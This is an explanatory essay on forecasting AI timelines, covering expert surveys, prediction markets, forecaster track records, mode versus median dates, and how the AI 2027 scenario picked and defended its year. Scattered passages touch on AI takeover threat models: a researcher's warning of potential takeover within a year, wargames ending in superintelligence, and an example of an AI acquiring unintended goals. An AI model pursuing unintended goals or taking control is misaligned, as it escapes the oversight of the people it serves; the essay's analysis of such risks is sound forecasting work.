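The newest round was also out of date when it appeared. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, points out that the survey's respondents expected AI to solve a major open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, with a computer-checked proof. Mathematics may be unusually suited to AI, so the 2042 date is not necessarily 28 years too late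 as well, but the respondents would probably give earlier dates today.

### A panel of experts and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute has repeatedly surveyed the same people since June 2025. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry, as well as superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and wrote out their reasons.

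The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's newest AGI forecasts, made in April and May 2026. To count as AGI, a system must be commercially available and, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. It must also cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. The panellists estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system existed. They then estimated the year in which the panel would reach that agreement, assuming that it did.

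The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI will arrive this century and, if it does, a median year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and a median year of 2047. Without the condition that AGI arrives this century, the experts' chance by 2050 is about 80% of 50%, or 40%, and their chance by 2065 is about 60%. A straight line between those points puts their overall median at about 2058. This is approximate, because the medians of separate answers may not match any one person's forecast when combined.

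A question about what the panel will agree on can be settled, but it can also mislead readers. An earlier question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked what share of panellists would eventually say that each description fitted best. The institute first presented the average answer for rapid progress, 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. According to a critic's comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the institute corrected this after complaints in which titotal played an important part. If everyone were sure that 23% of the panel would choose the rapid description, the average would be 23%, even if nobody thought rapid progress was the most likely outcome.

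The answer format also affects survey results, especially for small probabilities. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute* (2025) describes an earlier survey by the institute in which people gave a median 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 when they answered in percentages, but a figure 750,000 times smaller when they answered in the form "1 in X".

### Prediction markets and forecasting sites

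In 2020, the median date for AGI on Metaculus, a website where people forecast for scores instead of money, was about 2070. By early 2026 it was about 2033. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) adds that the site's users gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029. It also reports that in January 2026 traders on Kalshi, a betting market, gave OpenAI a 40% chance of achieving AGI by 2030, while those on Polymarket gave a 9% chance of AGI by 2027.

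These numbers refer to different events, so they shouldn't be read as points on one curve. If OpenAI alone had a 40% chance of getting there by 2030, the chance that at least one company would was also at least 40%. A straight line between the two Metaculus figures gives only about 31% for 2030. Either the definitions differ or the two groups of forecasters disagree, and anyone combining their numbers has to find out which.

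Betting also works badly for distant events, because the money is tied up until the question is settled. At 4% interest, a dollar paid in ten years is worth 68 cents today. Unless the market pays interest on deposits, someone certain that AGI will arrive within ten years would pay no more than 68 cents for a contract that pays a dollar at the end of that period if it does. Sarma and colleagues add that few people trade on such long-term questions, so a rich trader could move the price, and that some traders have a stake in what the public believes about AI. Sarma and colleagues rate the direction in which dates have moved as a robust signal and any specific date as a weak one.

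### The same evidence, different dates

FutureSearch, a forecasting company, helped write the timelines supplement to AI 2027. In *AI 2027, 6 Months Later* (2025), it says it expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters did. Its reasons concerned business strategy more than time horizons. The AI 2027 scenario depends on at least one leading company devoting most of its resources to AI for its own use, and FutureSearch thought companies might prefer to sell products. In October 2025 it judged that only Anthropic was concentrating heavily on speeding up its own research, while OpenAI had moved towards consumer products and xAI and Meta had other priorities.

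This argument takes an outside view, based on what usually obstructs plans like these, however the technology develops. The supplement's methods did not account for the possibility that a company would sell videos instead. The argument has since weakened, because the scenario requires only one company to pursue such a plan and METR has found a large speed-up at Anthropic.

That finding was published in November 2026, and people who took it seriously drew different conclusions from it. Lifland and colleagues came to expect a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027, but Zvi Mowshowitz still thought a SAR that year was somewhat less likely than not. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to a SAR existed by the end of 2028.

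Zvi also reports that Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks progress is on course to become very rapid very soon, with a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. Christiano wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. He was a prominent defender of gradual takeoff, so his alarm is harder to dismiss as what he would have said anyway. Zvi considers losing control of the future in 2027 possible but unlikely. The two views are hard to compare exactly, because "potential" is not a probability and a takeover is a different event from a SAR.

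Zvi thought much of this updating should have happened months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were moving. If so, METR's report mainly persuaded people to believe claims they had discounted as company publicity. A forecaster who changed a date after reading it should ask how much of the change came from new facts rather than from deciding to trust old ones.

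### How much agreement is worth

By 19 November the new dates were in the press: Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported experts saying that superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year. Several experts agreeing is stronger evidence than one expert's opinion only to the extent that they could have been wrong separately. If *n* forecasters are equally accurate and the correlation between their errors is *r*, averaging them is worth as much as averaging

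*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.5, ten forecasters are worth 1.8 independent ones, and even a thousand are worth less than two. Nobody has measured *r* for AI timelines, but there are good reasons to think it is high.

The forecasters read and talk to one another. Lifland recalls that his AGI median moved from 2038 to 2035 in 2024 at least partly because he was spending time around people with shorter timelines. Kokotajlo moved his from 2027 to 2028 in early 2025, mainly because of an argument that Lifland and Jurkovic were developing. Learning from colleagues is sensible, but it makes their agreement weaker evidence. In November 2026 many of them were also relying on the same METR report about one company, so any mistake in it would affect all of those forecasts.

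People also choose their field partly because of what they believe about it. In 2021 Lifland allowed for this by assuming that people drawn to AI and AI safety tend to favour short timelines. A comparison of two surveys suggests how large the effect can be. The 421 people in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* came mostly through a newsletter and social media posts by AI Digest, a website about AI. Their median date for HLMI was 2030, while AI Impacts respondents, asked a similarly worded question at about the same time, gave a median of 2042. The 12-year difference must come largely from who answered. Neither group is neutral, since AI Digest's posts attracted people already worried about AI and the AI Impacts survey probably missed many of those building the most advanced systems.

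Surveys, markets and models are only partly independent of one another, so their shared shift towards earlier dates is weaker evidence than Sarma and colleagues suggest when they call the methods independent. The people answering surveys and betting in markets can read the models, and all three groups see the same product releases. The same review warns that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can make their errors correlated. It adds that the companies investing most heavily often make the boldest predictions, so their spending does not independently confirm what they say.

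When forecasters share most of their information, their disagreements can be more useful than their agreement. FutureSearch disagreed with its co-authors about what companies would do with their AI, which outsiders could observe. Readers learned more from this than they would have from another forecaster agreeing on 2028.

### How the forecasters have scored

Nobody can yet score a forecast of superintelligence, but many shorter-term forecasts can now be checked. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 superforecasters and experts for a tournament about threats to humanity. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares their answers with the outcomes of the first 38 questions. The table shows the probability each group gave to AI achievements that later happened.

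| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected AI to progress more slowly than it did, and the superforecasters were further off. Both also overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in removing carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not cautious about all technology. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than one person's forecasts, but no more accurate than extending the current trend. Combining forecasts this way doesn't remove mistakes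 that most forecasters share, such as the belief that AI would progress more slowly.

LEAP's panellists have since made the same mistake. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that the median expert expected a top score of 14% on a hard programming benchmark in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of the benchmark's problems. In the spring 2026 survey, the median expert expected the longest 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before that survey closed, METR had already published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview.

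The 421 people in Epoch AI's study did better on benchmarks. For the end of 2025 they predicted 40% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the result was 40.7%. Their forecast was too low for a cybersecurity benchmark (62% predicted, 82% actual) and slightly too high for a software one (88% predicted, 80.9% actual). But they expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Some of that error came from an outdated starting figure in the survey.

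Todd looked at forecasts over the 18 months to October 2026 and found that nearly everyone had underestimated the pace of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and AI researchers somewhat less. The heads of AI companies were usually slightly too optimistic, and things they predicted would happen in six months typically took six to 18. Todd often underestimated progress too, and had given AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027. But he and most others correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

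These results are a reason to distrust late dates that depend on AI capabilities improving slowly, but they are less useful for judging dates that are late for other reasons. In Epoch AI's study, people who expected HLMI by 2030 and people who expected it later scored about the same. In the 2022 tournament, there was also no clear relation between short-term accuracy and beliefs about long-term risks. Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who has argued for timelines of several decades, disagree mostly about what benchmark scores mean for real work, which a year of accurate benchmark forecasts cannot settle.

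### Mixing a model with an outside forecast

A forecaster who trusts neither the model nor the outside view completely can mix them. If *M*(*t*) is the model's probability that AGI has arrived by year *t*, *P*(*t*) is the outside probability and *w* is the weight on the model, then

combined probability = *w* × *M*(*t*) + (1 − *w*) × *P*(*t*).

The model in the next table is invented. The outside view uses the LEAP experts' figures that don't assume AGI arrives this century. Its values for 2031 and 2035 are invented.

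| Chance of arrival by the end of | Model alone | 75% model | 50% model | 25% model | Panel alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 50% | 40% | 29% | 19% | 8% |
| 2035 | 65% | 52% | 40% | 27% | 14% |
| 2039 | 75% | 61% | 48% | 34% | 20% |
| 2050 | 85% | 74% | 63% | 51% | 40% |
| 2065 | 90% | 83% | 75% | 68% | 60% |
| **Median** | **2031** | **2035** | **2041** | **2050** | **2058** |

Giving the panel a quarter of the weight delays the median by just over three years, and giving it another quarter delays it by more than six years more. The delays grow because the combined probability rises more slowly at later dates. With equal weights the median is 2041, earlier than the midpoint between 2031 and 2058. The chance of arrival by 2031 falls more steadily, by about ten percentage points for each quarter of the weight given to the panel. Someone who gives the model a quarter of the weight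 would publish a median of 2050 but should still plan for a 19% chance of AGI by 2031.

Both distributions have to describe the same event. LEAP counts a system as AGI only once it is on sale and most of the panel recognise it. A forecast of when a company will first have such a system internally should therefore use earlier dates than the panel's. The dates should probably move earlier still, because the panel answered six months before METR's assessment of Anthropic. A forecaster who has already used the panel's opinions to choose the model's inputs should give the panel less weight here, to avoid counting it twice.

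Past accuracy can help set the weights, but it is easy to give it too much influence. Suppose someone trusted the experts and the superforecasters equally in 2022 and then saw the four AI results in the earlier table. If those results count as a single surprise, to which the experts gave a probability of 24.6% and the superforecasters 9.7%, the weight on the experts should rise from 50% to 72%. If they count as four independent surprises, it should rise to 98%. The right weight is probably closer to 72%, because the same general improvement in language models produced all four results.

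## Choosing which date to publish: median, mode or a single run

A forecaster who has settled on a distribution still has to choose which date to put in a headline or title. The median, the mode and the date from a single run are all defensible choices, and they can be years apart. AI 2027 took its title from one of these dates, and many readers later compared that date with another.

### One belief, several dates

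The lognormal distribution is a convenient description of an uncertain wait. The logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve, so the wait itself is never negative, and a wait of more than twice the median is exactly as likely as one of less than half the median. The curve has two parameters, the median wait *m* and a spread *σ*, which also fix the mode and the mean:

mode = *m* × e^(−*σ*²)

mean = *m* × e^(*σ*²/2).

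Suppose that in April 2025 a forecaster estimates a median of three years until AGI, with a spread of 0.7, and for simplicity ignores the possibility that AGI never arrives. The mode is 1.8 years away, in early 2027, the median is in spring 2028, and the mean is 3.8 years away, in early 2029. The forecaster could truthfully name any of these years, but a reader who heard 2027 one month and 2029 the next would think the forecast had changed.

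In this example AGI has a 23% chance of arriving during 2027, compared with 20% for 2026 and 17% for 2028. That makes 2027 the most likely year, but there is a 77% chance that AGI arrives in some other year, and a 55% chance that it arrives later. Choosing 2027 gives the best chance of naming the exact year, while choosing the median gives the smallest average error. The mean is the best choice only if errors are weighted by their square, so that an error of four years counts as sixteen times as bad as an error of one.

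The gaps between these dates depend on how uncertain the forecaster is. In the next table, the median wait stays at three years and only the spread changes.

| Spread | Mode | Median | Mean | Chance of arrival by the mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | December 2027 | April 2028 | May 2028 | 38% |
| 0.7 | February 2027 | April 2028 | February 2029 | 24% |
| 1.0 | May 2026 | April 2028 | March 2030 | 16% |

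If a forecaster becomes less certain but keeps the same median, the most likely date moves earlier. An early mode can therefore come from great uncertainty as well as from a firm belief that AGI is near, and a reader can't tell which from the mode alone. The mode, unlike the median, also depends on how the future is divided into periods. If each period were 10% longer than the one before, instead of every period being a year, the most likely period in all three rows would be the one around April 2028.

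Simulation models add another candidate, the date from a single run with every input set to its median. The AI Futures Project distinguishes this date from the median across many random runs and warns that the two sometimes differ significantly. A single run is easy to display on a website and to explain, because a reader can follow one path from start to finish. It gives exactly the median date if the model calculates the wait by multiplying independent lognormal quantities, but usually gives a date earlier than the median if the model adds up the lengths of successive stages.

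### Adding up the likeliest steps

Suppose a scenario has three stages: automating coding, automating the rest of AI research, and getting from there to superintelligence. The stages have independent lengths, each lognormally distributed with a median of 12 months and a log standard deviation of 1. The most likely length of each stage is then 12/e, or about 4.4 months. A scenario that gives each stage its most likely length reaches superintelligence in about 13 months, while one that uses the medians, as a median-parameter run does, takes 36.

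Both writers finish too early. There is no exact formula for the median of a sum of lognormals, but the usual approximation replaces the sum with a single lognormal that has the same mean and variance. The three means add up to 59.4 months and the variances to 2,018. The squared spread of the total is then

ln(1 + 2,018 / 59.4²) = 0.45,

which gives a median of about 47 months. The 13-month story isn't even the likeliest total, which is about 30 months, and the chance of finishing that fast is only 2% or 3%. A stage can beat its likeliest length by 4.4 months at most, but it can overrun by years, and with three stages there are three chances of a long overrun.

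Correlation between the stages shrinks the error, as in the earlier example of adding coding and takeoff times, and with perfect correlation both shortcuts are correct.

| Correlation between the logarithms of the stage lengths | Sum of the modes | Mode of the total | Sum of the medians | Median of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 months | 30 months | 36 months | 47 months |
| 0.5 | 13 months | 21 months | 36 months | 42 months |
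| 1 | 13 months | 13 months | 36 months | 36 months |

AI forecasts probably belong somewhere between the top and bottom rows. Early coding dates are linked to fast takeoffs, so we should expect some correlation between stages, but other causes of delay, such as a court order or a security breach, would delay only one stage. A scenario writer who relies on the correlation should be able to say whether the uncertainty shared across stages is larger than the uncertainty specific to each one.

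The same problem affects events as well as durations. Lifland's example is an extraordinary event with a 3% chance of happening each month. It probably won't happen in any given month, so a writer who picks the most likely outcome for each month always leaves it out. But over the 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027, the chance that it happens at least once is 63%. A scenario written this way contains no surprises, even though the real future will probably include some.

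The likeliest outcome also depends on how finely the writer divides the possibilities. Suppose an AI has a 30% chance of ending up with the goals its makers intended, and a 3.5% chance of each of twenty specific wrong goals. The intended goals are the likeliest single option, even though the AI has a 70% chance of ending up with wrong ones. A writer can avoid being misled by this by first deciding whether the goals are more likely to be right or wrong, and then choosing the likeliest specific version.

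AI 2027 was written without a formal rule for handling this difficulty, although its writers knew about it. Lifland says they tried to make the story as detailed as they could while keeping it plausible, and tried not to make it too normal. He thinks they probably should have included more strange events, but each would have been unlikely on its own and would have given critics something to attack.

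### How AI 2027 got its year

The year 2027 was Kokotajlo's median for AGI when work on the first version began in early 2024, so the writers did not set out to publish a mode. Lifland recalls on AXRP that AI systems already seemed very good at most things except long tasks that need many steps, and that companies had not yet trained them much for those. It seemed that a few more tenfold increases in such training might be enough. Kokotajlo also could not find a benchmark that, on its current trend, would last beyond 2027 or perhaps even 2026.

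By publication, Kokotajlo's median was 2028. The team considered moving the whole story about a year later but decided against it. Lifland says that shifting it to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work, and Kokotajlo thought the change would make little difference to the story's implications. Kokotajlo's most likely year was still 2027, which was also at or close to the others' most likely year. At the launch, Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that they kept 2027 because it was still the modal prediction and "would be annoying to change".

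The mode therefore played no part in choosing 2027 and only served to justify keeping it. The year can still be a reasonable choice, since a story has to be set in some year and the most likely one is a natural candidate. But the work needed to rewrite a draft has no bearing on when AGI will arrive. Kokotajlo has said that the team would have rewritten the story if its modelling had made 2027 look implausible. That is a weaker test than asking which year best represented the authors' views.

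Alexander, whose own median was later than Kokotajlo's, suggested thinking of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning one faster than about 80% of possible futures. This is compatible with 2027 being the mode. In the lognormal example with a spread of 0.7, there is a 76% chance that superintelligence arrives after the most likely date. "Mode" and "80th percentile fast scenario" were both accurate descriptions, but they leave very different impressions, and the title included neither.

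The scenario's wording made it harder to tell what the year represented. Kokotajlo and colleagues open by calling the story their "best guess". Further down, they describe the pace of AI progress during 2027, when AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing people at everything, as roughly their median guess. They add that progress could plausibly be up to about five times faster or slower, so the scenario's one-year takeoff could take anywhere from about ten weeks to five years. Because the takeoff starts near their mode and runs at about their median speed, its end date is not exactly a mode or a median.

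It is also unclear which event the modal year refers to. The website's foreword gives it as the year for AGI, Lifland describes it as the year of the takeoff, and newspapers have applied it to automated coding. All three happen in 2027 in the story, so readers can't see the difference there. But the authors' forecasts give each event its own distribution, and the chance that all three happen in 2027 must be lower than the chance that any particular one does.

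Defenders of the choice argue that publishing a mode is fair if the authors say it is a mode and it falls roughly between the 15th and 85th percentiles. The lognormal example passes this test easily with a spread of 0.7, where the mode is at the 24th percentile, but only just passes with a spread of 1. Defenders also argue that 2027 was the date if things went as expected, while the later medians allowed for delays that nobody could name in advance. They describe the process accurately, but they concede the problem with building a scenario from the most likely steps, because some delay is likely even if each possible delay is unlikely.

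The remaining defence of the 2027 date is that it serves as a warning. An event can deserve attention now even if it has less than a 50% chance of happening by 2027, and a story set in the 2030s might have seemed less urgent. Lifland has said that one aim of the scenario was to reach a wide audience, though the authors did not pick 2027 to attract attention.

Critics, including people who share the authors' fears, objected mainly to the title. They argued that most readers take a year in a title as a prediction, whatever the footnotes say, so if 2027 passes quietly, readers will conclude that the authors were wrong and may dismiss everyone else who warns about AI too. The team had surveyed opinion on possible titles. Kokotajlo's first choice was *What 2027 Looks Like*, after his 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like*. Of his top three, he now thinks only *What Superintelligence Looks Like* would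 have been better than the title they used. One reply to the critics is that if AI has plainly become transformative by the end of 2027, nobody will object to the title, and that otherwise *AI 2029* would have been no better. But two years can make more difference than that implies. In the lognormal example, the chance of arrival rises from 45% by the end of 2027 to 74% by the end of 2029.

### The postponement that wasn't quite one

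In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote on X that progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario. He added that the authors' timelines had been longer than 2027 when they published and were now a bit longer still, at around 2030 with a lot of uncertainty. Marcus's *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* treated this as withdrawing a prediction. He also reported that Sriram Krishnan, a senior policy adviser at the White House, was angry at having been misled.

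Marcus had some reason to complain. AI 2027 had reached senior politicians, and if he described Krishnan's reaction correctly, at least one official had understood 2027 as the expected date. But Marcus then said that AGI was not coming in Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029, and never had been. A median of around 2030 does not imply that, and Kokotajlo's distribution from early 2026 gave a 28% chance of AGI during that term. Marcus also counted Kokotajlo as agreeing that AGI would probably not arrive this decade, but two months later Kokotajlo's median was December 2030, which means even odds of AGI by the end of that year.

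A second round of stories followed when the AI Futures Project released its new model at the end of December. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that the group had revised its date for superintelligence from late 2027 to 2034, and called this a delay of about three years, although the dates are more than six years apart. The article also quoted Kokotajlo's "around 2030". The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, which the Guardian ran under almost the same headline, still gave the wrong impression, even though it mentioned that 2027 was a "most likely" guess and that some of the authors had longer timelines.

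In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published a list of the errors. The Guardian, The Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror had compared the old mode with the new model's median-parameter result. They had also implied that this result was Kokotajlo's view, but it came from Lifland's inputs, which the model's website used by default and labelled as his. The Washington Post had also compared the old mode with Kokotajlo's new medians.

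The table shows how much the choice of comparison matters. It treats a year given without a month as the middle of that year.

| What is compared | Old date | New date | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's mode for AGI, then and now | 2027 | 2028 | 1 year |
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI, then and now | 2028 | December 2030 | 2.5 years |
| Old mode for AGI with Kokotajlo's new median | 2027 | December 2030 | 3.5 years |
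| Superintelligence in the story with the new model's result from Lifland's inputs | Late 2027 | 2034 | More than 6 years |

Only the top two rows compare the same statistic for the same person. Their delays differ because Kokotajlo's distribution had become wider as well as later, and the later years gained more probability than the peak lost. A journalist could have reported either number alone without misleading readers, provided the article named the statistic. The bottom row mixes two people and two kinds of number, which accounts for most of the delay it shows.

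The group accepted part of the blame for not reporting its old medians or its new mode very prominently. In November, it had already added a note to the scenario's foreword explaining the difference. It also changed the website's default inputs to Kokotajlo's. Most people had formed an impression of the scenario before these corrections. The story of a postponement was soon out of date as well, because by April 2026, according to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 back to mid-2028.

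### The case for broad timelines

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes on existential risk, argues that no single year is an adequate forecast. He asks people to adopt a wide distribution and plan for all of it, rather than choose between short and long timelines. Ord forecasts transformative AI, meaning AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the pace of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years.

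One of Ord's reasons for a broad range is that well-informed people still disagree. A narrow range implies that almost all of those who disagree are mistaken, and nobody can judge so many kinds of expertise that confidently. The other reason is that the experts' own distributions are broad. Kokotajlo is famous for short timelines, but his early 2026 distribution for AGI peaked in 2028 with only a 27% chance of arrival by then. Its median was 2030, and its 80% range ran from 2027 to after 2050. In 2023, Kokotajlo, Ege Erdil and the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra each published a distribution for when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but the curves had the same lopsided shape and overlapped a great deal.

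This is a good argument against narrow ranges, but a much weaker one for any particular median. Kokotajlo's and Ord's distributions are both broad, and their medians are eight years apart, although Ord's milestone is probably the harder one to reach. The mode is even less useful for distinguishing such views. A lognormal curve with Ord's median and 10th percentile has a spread of about 1.08 and peaks in about 2030, only two years after Kokotajlo's peak, so readers who saw only the most likely years would have thought the two nearly agreed.

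Ord thinks most people treat a named year as a deadline, after which they may complain that nothing has happened. If a forecaster gives a median of "four years", people hear roughly three to five, when the forecaster may mean anything from one to twenty-five. Ord expects this to hurt the AI 2027 team, and others who worry about AI, once 2027 arrives, because so many outlets reported the scenario as a sharp prediction. He has an imagined policymaker summarize Kokotajlo's probability curve by saying that nobody knows, that AGI could come next year or six presidential terms from now, and that there is a one-in-five chance AGI falls outside even that range.

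A single year is also a poor basis for planning. Kokotajlo's distribution puts 28% on the current presidential term, 35% on the next, 13% on the one after and 24% on later ones. Under that distribution, someone who prepared only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of preparing for the wrong one. Ord warns officials that uncertainty may tempt them to pick whichever credible date suits them or to wait until the experts agree. By the time they agree, it may be too late for anything except crude measures.

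A planner might want a date that is neither the mode nor the median. Suppose each year of being unprepared is nine times as bad as each year of being ready too soon. The best date to be ready by is then the one with a 1 in 10 chance of arrival before it, since 1/(1 + 9) is 10%. In the example from April 2025, that date is June 2026, nearly two years before the median. Someone deciding whether to start a long project instead needs the chance that AI arrives before the project has its effect, which can be read from the same curve. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a book that needs five years to have an effect keeps about 80% of its expected value.

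The strongest disagreement with Ord is over what people who already work on AI risk should work on. He thinks they may neglect projects that take five years or more, such as founding a research field or an institution. Critics who accept the broad distribution reply that most of these people should still concentrate on early arrival, because fewer people are working on the problem now than will be later, early arrival is more dangerous, and it is easier to plan for a world that resembles the present. They add that work aimed at early dates usually remains useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at late dates is less often useful if it comes early. Ord accepts that work done now has an advantage because the field is neglected, but thinks a good enough long project can outweigh it.

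One critic gives a 50% chance that AI research will be fully automated within five years. If that would make Ord's book obsolete, the book keeps half its expected value instead of four fifths. A five-year project could still be worth starting at those odds, but only if it were at least twice as valuable as the best alternative with immediate benefits. Ord's essay predates METR's assessment of Anthropic, which moved several forecasters towards the critic's position.

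Other critics think Ord's milestone is too vague. People could argue for years about whether AI "could" take over, and a doubling of technological progress might come well before or after that point. Ord replies that a precise test would often miss what matters. For example, the date when AI can do 99% of remote jobs might depend on the last few jobs people reserve for humans for legal or personal reasons, and a forecaster would still have to estimate how that date relates to the deadline for making AI safe. Both concerns are valid, and a forecaster can address them by publishing a checkable milestone with an estimate of the time between it and the event people care about.

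Some also complain that few people can use a probability distribution in conversation. Ord suggests giving two dates in one sentence, saying that leading forecasters can't rule out arrival before 2030 and think it will probably happen before 2040. Another suggestion is to publish the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, which in the April 2025 example would be about February 2027, April 2028 and January 2030. Three dates are harder to remember than one, but a reader who has seen them is unlikely to think the forecast has failed if superintelligence hasn't arrived by 1 January 2028.

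### What a published date should state

Most of the confusion over AI 2027 came from missing labels. Anyone who publishes a date should name the milestone and the statistic, because a modal year for AGI can't be compared with a median for superintelligence. They should also state whether the date is one person's final judgment or a model's output and, if it is a model's output, whose inputs produced it and whether it comes from one run or many. Finally, they should include the day the forecaster made it and the assumption about deliberate slowdowns.

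Forecasters should publish at least one early and one late percentile with the central date, and the probability that the event never happens if that is not negligible. When the forecast changes, they should show the old and new values of the same statistic side by side in the main text. If the milestone has also changed, they should convert the old forecast to the new milestone before calculating how far the date has moved.

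A scenario also needs a sentence explaining why its writer chose that date. A writer may choose the mode because it is the most likely year, the median because arrival is equally likely before or after it, or an early percentile to show what a lack of preparation would mean. Ord says that if transformative AI arrived by 2028, he would bet on something like the AI 2027 story. That is a judgment about what an early arrival would look like, not about how likely it is.

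The invented forecaster of April 2025 could put all of this in a short note: "This is my own judgment as of April 2025, assuming that nobody deliberately slows AI down and that AGI arrives eventually. I give a 10% chance that a company will have AGI internally by June 2026, 50% by April 2028 and 90% by August 2032. I set the story in 2027 because it is the most likely single year, at 23%."

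## Writing the scenario

After choosing a date and a takeoff speed, scenario writers still have to decide most of the story, including the AI's goals, which officials notice what is happening and what rival countries do. Kokotajlo and his co-authors started from the present and repeatedly asked what would happen next.

### How the team drafted AI 2027

Lifland wrote a first version of the scenario in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo, and Larsen joined them around the middle of that year. Kokotajlo and colleagues say they wrote the period up to mid-2025, then the next period, and so on until they reached an ending. They then scrapped the draft and started again. In the printed edition, they write that they did this many times.

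The draft that became the published text dates from December 2024. In a mid-2025 interview, jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, Kokotajlo recalls that more than 100 people commented on the draft at the end of that December. The team spent the next few months answering the comments and building the website, while Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging. Kokotajlo estimates that the project took five people more than half a year of full-time work. His 2021 scenario had taken him about two months of half-time work.

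Starting over lets writers revise the early chapters to set up later events. If China steals a model in February 2027, for example, its spies need a reason and an opportunity in 2026. The team says it was not aiming for any particular ending, but aiming for one is harder to avoid in a later draft, when the writers already know how the previous draft ended.

When the drafts reached the fast-moving months of 2027, the team stopped writing and ran wargames, which it calls tabletop exercises. About 25 of these informed the scenario. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page describes a four-hour game for 8 to 14 people. Players have included AI company researchers, congressional staff and journalists. The game begins in April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen it. Most games end with superintelligence. In some, governments leave power to the leading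 company or Taiwan is invaded, and a few have escalated to a third world war.

The team considered publishing the events of one game as the scenario, but instead wrote its own story and borrowed ideas from several games. The games can suggest how people might react to a superhuman coder and a theft, but they aren't evidence that either will happen, because every game starts with both.

### What came from the models

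The research supplements on the website make the story look like the output of a set of models. Kokotajlo and Lifland later reconstructed from memory how the parts were really connected.

| Part of the story | Where it came from | What the supplement contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | A forecast begun in early 2024 | The team copied its figures into the story |
| The AI's goals | A list of hypotheses that grew into the supplement | The team used the goal it thought likeliest |
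| Theft and cyberattacks | Mostly the team's judgment | It supported the theft and settled some details |
| Speed of takeoff | At first, a simplified version of Davidson's model | It helped the team choose and space the milestones, and served as a check |
| Year of AGI | Kokotajlo's median in early 2024 | It mostly explained and checked a year already chosen |
| Politics | Guesses, after asking people in Washington | There was no supplement |

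The team used a model's output most directly where that was easy. Lifland told AXRP that they could change the computing figures after writing the story without affecting much else, unlike the year or the speed of takeoff. The dates, which readers cared about most, were therefore among the hardest things to revise if a model result came late.

This affects how much a criticism of a supplement damages the story. If the computing forecast contains a mistake, figures in the story are wrong. A mistake in the timelines supplement doesn't change the original reason for choosing 2027. But that reason was a judgment supported by a cruder calculation, and the supplement gives it less independent support than a reader might assume.

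### Likely events and typical futures

A writer who chooses the likeliest outcome each month will always leave out Lifland's event with a 3% monthly chance, even though it has about a 52% chance of happening within two years (1 − 0.97²⁴). The problem grows when many such events are possible. Suppose there are five independent kinds of surprise, each with a 3% monthly chance. The probability of two years with no surprises is then only 2.6%. That is still 32 times the probability of any particular history with exactly one surprise, of a given kind in a given month. A writer looking for the single likeliest history would therefore choose the one with no surprises, although a typical future would contain three or four.

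To write a typical future, a forecaster could list possible shocks, give each a monthly probability, use random numbers to decide which ones occur, and then work out the consequences. A single draw might be unusual, so it would be better to write several short stories this way before choosing one to develop. AI 2027 did not use this procedure, and Lifland thinks its scenario probably had too few surprises.

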